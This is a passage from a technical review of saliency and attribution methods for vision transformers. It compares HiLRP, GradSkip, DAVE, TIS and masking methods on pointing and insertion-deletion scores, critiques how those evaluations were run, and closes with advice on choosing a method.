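Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is a good default for vision transformers without linear attention because it takes little computation. This is reasonable as a claim about computation, but their statistical tests don't show that gradient methods localize better than masking methods. Although SmoothGrad had the best average rank, it was significantly better than only the plain gradient and gradient times input.

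### Newer gradient and relevance methods

HiLRP extends relevance propagation to hierarchical transformers such as Swin. It sorts a model's operations into four types (linear maps, products of two activations, normalization or gating, and rearrangement) and gives each type one rule. A new architecture then needs no new rules if it uses only these operations. Nishankar and colleagues tested HiLRP against three masking methods, again without TIS or ViT-CX. The pointing scores on six of the models were:

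| Model | HiLRP | LIME | Occlusion | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| DeiT-B | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Swin-B | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

HiLRP does best on the models for which its rules were missing before. On the plain ViT-B, all three masking methods beat it. It loses on MobileViT-v2 because that model uses operations outside the four types.

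The conservation check used for HiLRP is also useful for other methods. AttnLRP, applied without suitable rules to five hierarchical models, produced relevance that summed to zero on four of them and to about three times the logit on Swin-B. Its maps still scored 0.80 to 0.98 in the pointing game, so localization alone would not have revealed the failure. HiLRP's relevance at the pixels summed to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the logit, which is better but far from exact conservation.

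Most of the baseline scores in the HiLRP paper match the August benchmark to two decimals, although the HiLRP paper reports using 100 images for its full grid and the benchmark reports using 1,000. At a score of 0.8, the standard error with 100 images is 0.04, so this close a match would be surprising if the scores had been measured separately. The two papers are best counted as one set of baseline results.

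GradSkip, by Buratti and colleagues, is the gradient method most directly compared with TIS. It takes one forward and one backward pass and needs about 257 times fewer operations than TIS. At each layer it gives more weight to attention heads that have large gradients or concentrate on few patches. It then divides the relevance between the attention step and the residual connection according to their estimated contributions. On ViT-Base, GradSkip scored 0.45 on insertion minus deletion with the mean colour, against 0.42 for TIS, and its pointing score was 0.868 against 0.823. On DeiT, it scored 0.47 against 0.42 on insertion minus deletion and 0.831 against 0.825 on pointing.

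The comparison is weaker than it looks. The ImageNet scores for TIS and ViT-CX are identical to those Englebert and colleagues reported, including the faulty ViT-CX differences. The pointing scores for RISE, TAM and Chefer and colleagues' first method also match theirs to three decimals on both models. New runs on another random sample would be unlikely to reproduce all of these scores, so Buratti and colleagues probably copied them, and the scores for GradSkip and TIS may not come from the same images.

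GradSkip's lead also depends on a setting that discards heads whose gradient signal is below a given share of the strongest head's. GradSkip scores 0.45 at the chosen share of 0.25, but 0.37 at 0 and 0.38 at 0.5, both below TIS. Buratti and colleagues tuned this setting on the ImageNet validation set, which also supplied the test images. They didn't test a blurred fill, the only fill with which TIS had already lost to a gradient method.

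GradSkip scored higher than TIS on SegFormer, a hierarchical transformer that labels every pixel. Its overlap with the annotated regions was 0.371, against 0.083 for TIS. TIS doesn't apply directly to hierarchical models and had to be adapted, so its low score may be due more to the adaptation than to the method.

*DAVE* addresses the instability of raw gradients. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, write each layer as an input-dependent linear map $L(X)$ applied to its input $X$, plus a constant. The derivative then has two parts:

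$$D_X F = L(X) + \bigl(D_X L(X)\bigr) X .$$

A layer's ordinary gradient is the sum of two parts. The first is what the layer does to this input, and the second is how the layer's behaviour would change if the input changed slightly. DAVE keeps only the first. For example, if a layer multiplies a value by 0.5 and the multiplier's sensitivity to the input contributes another 4, the ordinary gradient is 4.5, but DAVE uses 0.5. DAVE then averages the result over small rotations, shifts and added noise, and multiplies the average by the pixel values.

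Dropping a patch can change how the remaining tokens attend to each other. TIS counts that effect, but DAVE largely leaves it out because it treats the attention weights as fixed for each version of the image.

Wróbel and colleagues illustrate DAVE's stability with an image rotated by 5 degrees and shifted by up to 20 pixels. DAVE highlights the same features before and after, while AttnLRP and LeGrad, which sums gradients with respect to the attention maps, do not. Both of these methods use a backward pass, so the example doesn't show how DAVE compares with masking methods. It also tests the kind of small movement that DAVE already averages over.

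### Access, budget and question

The choice of method often depends on how much access the user has to the model. If a classifier returns only class scores, the available options are RISE, LIME and occlusion. TIS needs more access than these, but no backward pass. Grad-CAM needs the activations and gradients of one layer, which most deep learning libraries provide. AttnLRP and HiLRP need new backward rules throughout the model, and missing a layer can corrupt the relevance scores without producing an error message.

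When masking would take too long, Chefer and colleagues' later method and GradSkip suit a plain ViT, while HiLRP has better evidence on hierarchical models. Users can also combine gradients and masking by computing a gradient map for every image and running TIS on those where the prediction is surprising or the stakes are high.

When there is enough compute to run both methods, the choice between them depends mostly on the question. The gradient is the right measurement of how a slight change in the pixels would affect the score, for example in a study of adversarial images, where a masking map could be misleading. Removing parts of a photograph is a more direct way to find out which ones the model needs for its answer, especially when the score has saturated. A claim about one particular region can be tested without either kind of map, by dropping that region's tokens. Repeating the test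 with other regions also missing shows whether the model can use one of them as a substitute.
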